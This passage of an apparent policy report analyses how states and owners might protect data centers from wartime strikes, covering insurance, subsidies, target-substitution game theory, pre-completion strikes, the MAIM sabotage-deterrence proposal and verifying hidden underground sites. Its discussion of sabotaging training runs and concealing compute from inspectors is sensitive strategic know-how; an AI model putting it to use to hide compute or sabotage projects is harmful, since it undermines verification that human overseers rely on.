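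Accounting value can also understate L. *Цели обработки данных* quotes a manager who says the average price of a server in Russia rose four- to fivefold between 2022 and 2026. Old processors that the owner can't replace may be worth more than they cost new. L also includes income lost during repairs, if protection would have prevented the outage. The Russian outlet ComNews estimates that a complete one-day shutdown would cost Yandex about 4 billion rubles, or $50 million.

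### Why owners buy less protection than a state may want

The owner counts only its own losses. If an attack on the invented campus also cost the rest of the country $30 billion, through failed services or a lost lead in AI, the total avoidable loss would be $58 billion. With protection and delay at $9.2 billion, the country breaks even at a q of 16 percent, while the owner breaks even only at 33 percent. If q is between those values, the country would gain from protection that the owner has no financial reason to buy.

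Delay may also cost the country less than it costs the owner. If a domestic competitor opens first and wins the customers, the owner loses the profit but the country still has the service. If D for the country is $1 billion instead of $5 billion, its break-even q falls to 9 percent. But a government racing a foreign rival may consider a year's delay worse than the risk of attack.

An owner that protects its site when its competitors don't risks losing customers to them. Customers who sign long contracts with the first campus to open may not move when a safer one opens a year later. An owner that expects its competitors to build ordinary sites will therefore probably build one too, even if all of them would accept a year's delay that applied to everyone.

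Debt reduces the owner's incentive further. Suppose the owner has put $10 billion of its own money into the campus and borrowed the rest against the campus alone. The owner can lose at most $10 billion, so with a delay it breaks even at 92 percent. The lenders carry the remaining risk and may demand protection before they lend.

Ordinary property insurance commonly excludes war, so the owner usually has to buy war cover separately. An owner without it bears the whole loss from an attack, which is a reason to protect the site. But that owner has no insurer to offer a lower premium for building shelters, or to inspect the site and insist on them. Owners may also expect the government to compensate them after a war, which would give them less reason to protect the site.

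### Insurance in 2026

Insurers increased ordinary cover for data centers during 2026. The insurance broker Aon (2026) raised the limit of its data center program to $2.5 billion in January and to $5 billion in July. The program covers construction, property damage and business interruption. Aon's July announcement also lists up to $1 billion of terrorism cover but doesn't mention war. A missile fired by a state would normally count as war, so an owner can't assume that a terrorism policy would pay.

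The largest policies typically insure up to $8.5 billion for projects worth up to $25 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Data centres are straining the insurance market*, so they cover only part of a modern campus. An $8.5 billion policy on the hypothetical $40 billion campus would leave $31.5 billion uninsured. Some policies start paying only after 12 or 24 hours of disruption. The reinsurer Swiss Re expects premiums for data center projects to rise from $11 billion today to $24 billion by 2030.

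Large technology companies increasingly insure themselves, and some have created small insurance companies to do so. This works for fires and tornadoes, because a company with many sites seldom loses several at once, but much less well in a war, as Yandex's three losses in four days suggest.

Commercial insurers have the same difficulty. War risks cluster in ways that policies for individual sites don't capture, according to research by the broker Howden cited in *AI data center boom is concentrating risks brokers haven't fully mapped* (Rosanes, 2026). Suppose an insurer covers ten campuses for $5 billion each. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of loss, the expected cost is $1 billion. If there is instead a 2 percent chance that one war destroys all ten, the expected cost is the same, but the insurer needs $50 billion to pay the claims. It has to charge for keeping that money available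 or refuse the business.

Howden also found that data center capacity 10 to 15 km from active conflict zones in 2025 was about 60 percent of the amount recorded in the previous five years, according to Világgazdaság. That distance matters for artillery, but a drone with a range of 1,000 km can reach many more sites. An insurer that relied on the 15 km limit would therefore miss most of the exposure.

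Insurance against stray drones is a growing business, according to *Stray Drones Spawn a Growing Area of the Insurance Market* (Tammik and Seputyte, 2026), whose examples include a solar farm at Dagda, Latvia. A stray drone usually damages one property, so it is much easier to insure against than a deliberate campaign of attacks on data centers.

### Who could pay

A subsidy can close the gap between the owner's interest and the country's. At a q of 20 percent, the owner in the first example expects to save $5.6 billion by spending $9.2 billion, so the government would have to contribute at least $3.6 billion. Cheap loans like those Russia is preparing would not be enough in this case, because a $4.2 billion loan at 5 percentage points below the market rate, repaid in ten equal yearly installments, would save the owner only about $1.2 billion in interest. A government can waste a subsidy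 on an owner that would have built the protection anyway, and it has to check that the money is spent on the protection.

Mandatory standards cost the treasury little and stop companies from gaining an advantage over domestic competitors by leaving out protection. Owners pay for the protection and pass on what they can to customers. Standards also apply to sites where the risk is too low to justify them, unless the government sorts sites by importance and location, as Russia's guidelines do. In the United States, owners decide on their own physical security, and by April 2026 the Trump administration had given no sign of wanting new security requirements specifically for data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026). If standards differ between countries, owners may build where the standards are weakest.

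Under a purchase contract, the government pays only for the protected computing it needs. Burying 100 MW of the hypothetical campus would cost $420 million at the same rate, compared with $4.2 billion for the whole campus. That could keep essential services running, although the other 900 MW would remain exposed. A long contract also gives the owner a guaranteed income to borrow against.

Russian President Vladimir Putin ordered private data centers by decree to set aside 10 percent of their capacity for the state within ten days, according to *ЦОДы ищут бункер*. The operators may keep using this capacity but must clear it within a day if the state needs it, and a government commission will set the maximum price. Oleg Izumrudov, who heads an association of Russian makers of data storage systems, considers this manageable because about 30 percent of commercial capacity is idle reserve. But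 the decree doesn't make the buildings any stronger, and if the price is too low, it also works like a tax on data centers and discourages new ones.

Public air defense spreads the cost over all taxpayers and can protect homes and power stations near the data center. But interceptors are scarce and expensive, and a government can't place a battery beside every site. The executive who estimated that Russia has about 250 data centers asked how many the defense ministry could help. Free protection encourages companies to build in dangerous places, since taxpayers bear part of the risk. The government could limit this by charging large campuses a fee or deciding in advance which areas it will defend.

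The Gulf states may find it easier to divide the cost of protection because they both invest in data centers and defend them. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, says they could build air defenses tied directly to data center clusters, national defenses that also cover hospitals and power grids, or a combination of the two. Defending clusters separately takes more dedicated equipment, but defending a whole country can cost more. Soliman wants developers to include security in the price of a project from the start. Gulf governments often supply the capital and so bear much of the loss if a data center is destroyed, which gives them a stronger reason to pay for its defense than a government that only collects taxes from it. Their American partners risk less of their own money, so they may still prefer the faster, unprotected design.

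## How protection changes what a rival attacks and when

A rival that can no longer destroy a data center may instead attack the substation that supplies it, a fab in another country or the company's software. This shift to a less protected target is called target substitution, and it limits the value of protection. Protection also takes time to build, which can give a rival a reason to attack before it is finished.

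### The attacker's choice

In the basic model, the defender first divides its protection among several sites. The attacker then looks at the result and picks the single target with the highest attack value:

attack value = value of the target × chance that the attack succeeds

*Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) and *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) analyze versions of this model. Both papers address terrorism, but the reasoning also applies to a state choosing where to send its missiles. The second paper summarizes Bier's research with the economists Santiago Oliveros and Larry Samuelson.

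The table gives attack values for three hypothetical targets in arbitrary units. It assumes that the defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

| Target | No protection | Data center buried | Power supply also protected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center | 10 × 0.8 = 8 | 10 × 0.2 = 2 | 2 |
| Power supply | 7 × 0.7 = 4.9 | 4.9 | 7 × 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Fab | 12 × 0.3 = 3.6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Attacker's best target | Data center, 8 | Power supply, 4.9 | Fab, 3.6 |

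Burying the data center lowers its attack value by 6, but the defender gains only 3.1 because the attacker attacks the power supply instead. If the defender also protects the power supply, it gains another 1.3, and the fab becomes the attacker's best target.

Much of the money spent on burial is wasted in this example. Any measure that lowered the chance of destroying the data center from 80 percent to just under 49 percent would also have led the attacker to strike the power supply instead. Thick walls and wide spacing might achieve that for much less than a cavern would cost.

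Suppose each unit of money lowers an attack's chance of success at one site by 10 percentage points. If the defender spends six units on the data center alone, the attacker's best result falls by 3.1, to 4.9. If the defender instead spends 4.3 units on the data center and 1.7 on the power supply, the attacker's result at either target is about 3.7, a reduction of 4.3 for the same money. Powell (2009) finds in *Sequential, Nonzero-Sum "Blotto"* that a defender who moves first should always make the attacker's best result as low as possible, even if the two sides value the targets differently.

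A measure that protects every site doesn't push the attacker toward a different target. Powell (2007) considers border defense and intelligence work, and the closest equivalent for data centers is area air defense. If air defense lowers an attack's chance of success by a quarter at every site, the data center's attack value falls from 8 to 6. The data center is still the attacker's best target, so the defender keeps the full gain of 2.

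Spare computing capacity elsewhere lowers the value of the target instead of the attack's chance of success. *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* describes a model with a third step, in which the defender limits the damage after the attack. If spare capacity halves the data center's value to 5, its attack value is 4, which is lower than the power supply's. The owner then gains 3.1, the same as from burying the data center.

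### What the attacker wants

The two sides may value the targets differently. Suppose the owner has good backups, so losing the data center costs the defender only 4. The power supply also serves a city, and losing it costs 9. The attacker still values them at 10 and 7. The defender's expected loss then depends on how far it protects the data center:

- Without protection, the attacker strikes the data center, and the expected loss is 4 × 0.8, or 3.2.
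- With burial, the attacker strikes the power supply, and the expected loss is 9 × 0.7, or 6.3.
- If protection stops at a 50 percent chance of success, the data center is still slightly the better target (5 against 4.9), and the expected loss is 2.

Burial nearly doubles the loss in this case. Bier concludes that a site can be too secure, and that a defender may be better off throwing money away than spending it on a site that is already well protected.

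A real defender can't adjust its protection so finely, because it doesn't know exactly what the attacker wants. In the first example, suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the rival cares so much about AI that it values the data center at 30. Even after burial, the data center would be that rival's best target, at 30 × 0.2, or 6. The defender's expected loss would fall from 8 to 2, the full gain of 6. Averaged over both possibilities, burial gains about 4. Burial is therefore worth more against a rival that wants to stop one AI project than against one that wants to do general economic damage.

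An attack also brings the rival losses, such as weapons used, damage from retaliation or lost trade. If those losses come to 4, the rival attacks only a target worth more than 4. With both the data center and the power supply protected, the best target is worth only 3.6, so no attack takes place. Protecting the power supply then gains the defender 4.9 instead of 1.3. If the losses come to 9, the rival would not have attacked even the unprotected data center, so all the protection is wasted. Bier therefore finds that higher losses for the attacker can either raise or lower the amount a defender should spend.

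In Bier's model, the defender should announce its protection, because an attacker who knows about it will choose a less damaging target or give up. But an attacker who doesn't know which buildings matter may find out by seeing which ones are hardened. Powell (2007), in *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability*, examines a related dilemma, in which extra protection helps a weak site but may also reveal that it is weak. An owner can hide which substations are important or weak by putting the same enclosures over all of them.

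### Owners who push attacks onto each other

Private owners may buy too little protection because other people bear part of the loss from an attack. They can also buy too much, because protecting one site can divert the attack to another. Suppose two companies own identical data centers and an attacker will strike one of them. An attack costs the owner 8, and each company can pay 3 to halve the damage.

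| What the companies do | Cost to company A | Cost to company B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither protects | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Only A protects | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Both protect | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If neither company protects its site, each faces an even chance of losing 8, an expected cost of 4. Company A can cut its expected cost to 3 by protecting its site, which sends the attacker to Company B. B then protects its own site to cut its expected cost from 8 to 5, and both end up worse off than if neither had protected its site. Bier calls this a security race and expects one decision-maker responsible for both sites to spend less. An insurer that covers both companies would also have no reason to reward protection that only moves the attack between them.

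Which effect is larger depends on how easily the attacker can switch targets. If a country has only one AI campus that a rival wants to stop, protecting it doesn't endanger a competitor, and the owner will probably buy too little protection. If the country has twenty similar campuses, owners may compete to be slightly harder to hit than the rest.

Protection rules based on size can also shift attacks to targets just below the threshold. Bier imagines a technology that makes buildings invulnerable but is affordable only for those above 100 stories, so terrorists attack 99-story buildings. Similarly, if a government required burial only for data centers of 1 GW or more, an enemy might attack 900 MW data centers instead.

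A state can't avoid the problem by protecting everything. With 250 equally attractive data centers and one attack, each has a 0.4 percent chance of being the target. Bier finds that as the number of targets grows, a central defender should eventually protect none of them, unless a few are much more likely to be attacked. The defender can still make attacking less attractive through retaliation or better intelligence.

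### Linked targets and several attacks

The first example treats the data center and its power supply as separate targets, although the data center can't run without power. Suppose an attacker gains 10 from stopping a campus and can do so by destroying the data halls (with an 80 percent chance of success), the substation (70 percent) or the cooling plant (90 percent). The campus's attack value is 9, the expected gain from attacking the cooling plant. Burying the data halls doesn't change that value, which falls only if the owner protects the cooling plant.

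If two sites can fully replace each other, an attacker has to stop both. If each attack has an independent 80 percent chance of success, both succeed 64 percent of the time. If burying one site cuts the chance of a successful attack on it to 20 percent, the chance of stopping both falls to 16 percent, and the attacker can't avoid the buried site by switching to the other one. The owner can therefore concentrate its protection on one site.

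Substitution matters less if the attacker can strike several targets. In the first example, an attacker with enough weapons for the two best targets expects 12.9 before burial and 8.5 afterward, so the defender gains 4.4. An attacker who can strike all three has no other target to switch to, so the defender gains the full 6. This assumes that the losses add up. *Modeling a Multitarget Attacker-Defender Game with Budget Constraints* (2017) considers a harder case, in which both sides divide limited budgets among many targets.

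Ukraine hit five Russian data centers in October 2026 and could still attack refineries and military bases. In a long war, protection may therefore save more than the single-target model implies, at least until the attacker runs short of weapons.

### Evidence from hijackings, embassies and substations

The best evidence of substitution comes from terrorism. American airports installed metal detectors in 1973, and hijackings fell. A combined analysis of five studies, summarized on the US Justice Department's CrimeSolutions website, estimates about six fewer hijackings per time period.

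*The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) used quarterly data from 1968 to 1988 and found that kidnappings, other hostage-taking and assassinations rose after airports installed metal detectors. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but increased assassinations. Sandler told the US National Science Foundation that the victims were officials and soldiers outside the protected compounds. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* reports that Enders found terrorists carried out one new complex attack of another kind for each hijacking the detectors prevented.

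Later work makes that result look less general. Hsu and Apel (2015), in *A Situational Model of Displacement and Diffusion*, studied groups that had attacked aircraft before the detectors arrived, and found a mixed pattern. They point to research on ordinary crime, where protecting one place often reduces crime at others too. Public Safety Canada warns in a summary that there are almost no high-quality studies of counterterrorism measures. Substitution sometimes happens, but a planner shouldn't assume that every prevented attack reappears elsewhere.

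Recent air campaigns offer examples but no clean test of the model. Russia reportedly switched from attacking Ukraine's sheltered transformers to attacking those protected only by gabions, which fits the model well. But Russia also acquired faster drones and heavier warheads during the same period, so its targets may have changed for other reasons. A proper test would compare attacks, including failed ones, on sheltered and unsheltered transformers before and after the shelters were built.

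Iran's strikes on the Emirates fit this pattern less well. Iran kept sending drones even though defenders stopped more than nine out of ten of them. It had well over a thousand drones, so it didn't have to save them for the easiest target.

The model's main weakness is that its inputs are hard to estimate. Nobody outside the attacker's government knows how it values a data center, and estimates of the chance of success are guesses until someone attacks. Some attackers also prefer a well-defended target because a successful strike on it brings more prestige. A government that buries a data center and calls it the heart of its AI program may therefore raise the target's value while lowering the chance that a strike succeeds.

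### Other ways to attack a buried site

An attacker can keep the same target but change the method of attack. The table gives a hypothetical data center a value of 10 and subtracts the cost of each method.

| Method | Cost | Net value on the surface | Net value after burial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drones | 0.5 | 10 × 0.8 − 0.5 = 7.5 | 10 × 0.05 − 0.5 = 0 |
| Heavy penetrating bombs | 4 | 10 × 0.9 − 4 = 5 | 10 × 0.5 − 4 = 1 |
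| Cyberattack | 1 | 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 | 10 × 0.3 − 1 = 2 |

When the facility is above ground, the attacker uses drones and the owner's expected loss is 8. Burying it makes a drone attack almost hopeless, so the attacker switches to a cyberattack and the expected loss falls by 5, to 3. The owner should spend any further money on computer security.

Iran's underground enrichment plants are the clearest real example of this change of method. The Stuxnet computer worm, which experts widely attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Natanz before researchers discovered it in 2010. In 2020 a leading nuclear scientist was shot dead near Tehran, and in 2021 an explosion cut the power at Natanz. Iran blamed Israel for both. In 2025 the United States dropped heavy bombs on the plants. Burial didn't prevent the earlier attacks, though it may not have caused them either, since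 sabotage is cheaper than an air raid and easier to deny.

Hendrycks and colleagues consider covert methods the most likely way to disrupt an AI project. Insiders or hackers could damage training data, model weights or the software that deals with faulty processors. Training runs vary in quality even when nobody interferes, so the owner may mistake sabotage for bad luck. To detect sabotage, an owner can keep signed copies of its data and code, require two people to approve changes, and repeat parts of a training run on separate machines.

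A rival can also sabotage equipment at the supplier. Even a deeply buried site may receive a transformer or cooling pump with a hidden defect, so the owner has to inspect equipment before installation and buy important parts from more than one maker.

A blockade works slowly. If a country imports all its AI chips and replaces a fifth of them each year, it loses no capacity on the first day of a blockade and about a fifth of its modern capacity after a year. Stockpiles delay the loss. Burial does not, and a buried site that needs diesel deliveries may be affected much sooner.

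Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, model competition between states as a struggle over processors, electricity, water, data and skilled workers, any of which an adversary can attack. For example, an adversary can spread or amplify local opposition to power and water projects so that a data center never gets the supplies it needs. The model is qualitative and gives no probabilities, but it includes targets that an engineer studying only the building would miss.

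### Attacks before the site is finished

Construction gives the attacker a limited time in which the site is easy to destroy. Suppose there is a chance, h, that a finished AI facility will threaten the rival enough to justify an attack. Stopping that threat is worth B to the rival, and any strike costs it C. An early strike is better than waiting if

h × s₁ × B − C > h × (s₂ × B − C)

where s₁ is the chance of success during construction and s₂ the chance afterward. If a later strike wouldn't be worth its cost, the right side is zero. The rival pays for an early strike even if the threat would never have appeared, so waiting has some value. With B at 20, C at 5 and s₁ at 0.9, the results are:

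| Finished site | Chance of success later | Early strike pays if h is above |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary surface site | 0.8 | 71% |
| Strengthened surface site | 0.5 | 38% |
| Deep underground site | 0.2 | 28% |

Burying a data center makes an attack less likely after completion but more likely before it. A rival can put off attacking an ordinary data center because it can still destroy the building later. Waiting is riskier when the data center is being built in a cavern, where it will be harder to destroy once finished.

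The result depends on how much an early strike achieves. Builders usually install the chips last, so an early strike destroys tunnels and machinery, and the owner can start again. If an early strike is worth only 10 because it delays the project rather than ending it, striking the underground site early is worthwhile when h is above 56 percent.

A large excavation is also hard to hide. Digging the 5 km of caverns that a 1 GW computer might need would remove about a million cubic meters of rock. Rock takes up about one and a half times as much space once broken, so trucks carrying 15 cubic meters each would make some 100,000 trips, or about 90 a day for three years. A working mine could disguise part of that traffic.

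Countries have attacked sites before they were finished or in use. In August 1943, American bombers hit a huge bunker that Germany was building at Watten in northern France to launch V-2 missiles, while some of the concrete was still wet. Germany abandoned its plan to launch from the bunker and later fired its V-2s from mobile launchers. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 before it began operating, and in 2007 destroyed a building in Syria that the International Atomic Energy Agency later judged very likely to have been a reactor.

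Other governments held back from striking early. Hendrycks and his colleagues mention that American officials considered attacking China's nuclear program in the early 1960s but didn't. Western leaders revealed Iran's underground plant at Fordow in 2009, while Iran was still building it. Israel's defense minister, Ehud Barak, later warned that Iran was approaching a "zone of immunity" from attack, but no one bombed the site until 2025. An unfinished bunker therefore gives a rival a reason to strike early, but the likely harm from starting a war may outweigh that reason for many years.

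An owner can reduce the danger by keeping its existing surface sites running until the new one opens, so that a strike on the excavation doesn't interrupt the owner's work. It can also build in sections and finish the roof and entrances of each before starting the next. Installing air defense early helps too, although it may draw attention to the site.

### MAIM's argument for leaving data centers exposed

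Hendrycks and his colleagues propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Their argument has four steps:

1. A state that builds AI far beyond human ability endangers its rivals, whether it controls the system and uses it against them or loses control of it.
2. The rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it succeeds.
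3. Sabotage is much easier than protecting the project against every form of it.
4. Each state knows this and doesn't attempt to dominate the others through AI.

Hendrycks and his colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious actions: spying, covert sabotage, open cyberattacks on data centers or their power plants, physical strikes, and finally wider hostilities, including threats to targets unrelated to AI. They consider physical strikes probably unnecessary, but the possibility of one supports the threat.

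Protection weakens the third step. If a state could bury its project safely, its rivals might fear they would soon be unable to stop it. The paper compares this with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defenses so that neither could expect to survive a nuclear war it started. It recommends formal understandings not to fortify large data centers, because even a rumor of fortification could alarm a rival.

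Besides the cooling problem, the paper objects to burial because of time and cost. An underground data center may take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars. Most of that money would pay for computing, however. At $38 billion per gigawatt, a 10 GW computer costs $380 billion on the surface, and a 40 percent increase in the cost of everything except the chips would add $48 billion. The 40 percent figure comes from much smaller sites, though, and in a race the extra years may matter more than the money.

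A further recommendation is to build large data centers far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that a strike wouldn't kill many civilians. However, remote sites may be farther from the air defenses around cities. Another recommendation is to open data centers to inspection, so that rivals can tell ordinary services from attempts at AI dominance and leave the ordinary services alone.

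### Objections to MAIM

Critics of MAIM dispute both the comparison with nuclear weapons and the claim that sabotage is easy. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but AI improves in many small steps, and rivals may disagree about which step justifies sabotage. A state that waits for certainty may act too late, while one that acts on suspicion may attack a harmless project and start a war.

Sabotage may also achieve less than the theory requires. If the owner keeps copies of its model's weights elsewhere, a strike on one campus delays the next model but doesn't remove the current one. If the owner can spread training over several sites, the attacker has to stop many of them, so an agreement that banned burial but allowed dispersion would still let owners make their training much harder to stop.

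A threat to bomb a nuclear-armed rival's data center may not be believable, because the rival could retaliate with much more than a cyberattack. Cyberattacks carry less risk, but their results are uncertain and the victim can fix the vulnerability they exploit. Deterrence based on the threat of cyberattacks could therefore fail without either side noticing until someone tested it.

The 2026 strikes show that cheap drones can put data centers out of service, which supports MAIM's claim that they are vulnerable. The strikes don't test its prediction about how rivals will behave, since Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war when they attacked, and none of them publicly said it was trying to prevent superintelligence. In April, Iran threatened to destroy the $30 billion Stargate data center in the Emirates, but Clancy and Naugle note that it didn't carry out the threat.

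### The case for sites that can survive

Nuclear strategy also offers an argument for protection. In 1959 the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter warned that bombers crowded onto a few vulnerable bases could invite a surprise attack. The United States and the Soviet Union later put missiles in submarines and concrete silos, so that neither side could disarm the other or had to launch in a hurry for fear of losing its weapons.

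The same reasoning can apply to data centers. Suppose a state believes its rival will attack first with probability q. The state would lose 10 units of value if an attack on its data center succeeded, and 5 if it struck first, which would prevent the attack. If attacks on a surface site succeed 80 percent of the time, the expected loss from waiting is 8q, so striking first is better when q is above 62.5 percent. If attacks on a buried site succeed only 20 percent of the time, the expected loss from waiting is at most 2, so waiting is always better.

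This calculation assumes that a first strike prevents the rival's attack. Destroying a missile base does that, but destroying a data center doesn't stop drones that are ready to launch, unless the rival needs the AI running there to direct them. The argument is therefore strongest for sites that run air defense, intelligence or cyber operations, and much weaker for a campus that trains future models.

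Both sides of the debate can cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It limited defenses that might have protected a country from retaliation, but it allowed the United States to place interceptors around a missile field and let both parties keep their silos hardened. The question for AI is whether a data center is more like a silo, which lets a state retaliate after an attack, or a national missile shield, which might let it dominate others safely.

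The effect of protection may depend on the size of the site. A buried site of 10 or 20 MW could keep a government's existing models running through a war, which gives it less reason to panic in a crisis. If the site were several gigawatts, the government could train more powerful models there while rivals lost their means of stopping the training. States might therefore accept small protected sites and object to very large ones, if they could tell the difference from outside.

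### Monitoring underground sites

Governments that limit AI development by agreement need to find each other's data centers and check what happens inside. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites can reliably find facilities above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 Nvidia H100 processors. In one test, a program that examined satellite images found every data center above that size but missed all four below it.

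Cooling equipment is the main clue that a building holds a large computer. A 10 MW computer fits into a building of about 2,000 square meters, and a row of large cooling towers looks strange beside such a small building. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43 percent of larger ones. Burial hides the building but not the towers. Towers beside a bare hillside would look even stranger, so a state hiding a computer this way would need a nearby factory or power station to explain them.

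Releasing the heat into water can hide it better. A site that releases 100 MW into a river flowing at 100 cubic meters per second warms the river by only about 0.24 °C after mixing. Inspectors might find the warmer water near the outlet if they knew where to look, but a satellite would have much more trouble detecting it. Inspectors could also find a steady load in electricity records if the government shared them honestly, but they might still confuse the site with a cryptocurrency mine, since the United States alone has 137 known mining sites, some as large as 500 MW.

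Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its data centers, nobody can rule out secret ones with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s or their equivalent, though they consider the larger size difficult to conceal. Sales and ownership records help limit how many chips could be hidden. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million unaccounted for. Their 10 MW limit rests on a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may do better.

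*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on searches for secret data centers. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, and inspectors can count them before anyone takes them underground. Tracking also works better than searching when chips are dispersed, because many small sites can train one model together. Chips sold before an agreement begins are harder to track, because inspectors have to find them first.

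A declared underground site may be easier to inspect than a surface campus. All racks must pass through a few tunnels, so cameras and inspectors at the entrances can count what goes in and out. Inspectors can also limit the capacity of the data cables. Scher and Thiergart suggest this as a way to let a site answer users' requests but not join a large training run.

Inspection works only while the owner lets the inspectors in. If the owner expels them from a surface campus, a rival can still watch construction, cooling and deliveries by satellite. At an underground site, satellite images show little more than the entrances and the heat, which is why the damage inside Fordow is still uncertain. A rival that can neither see inside the site nor destroy it may assume the worst, so an agreement that permits burial should settle in advance what happens if inspections stop.
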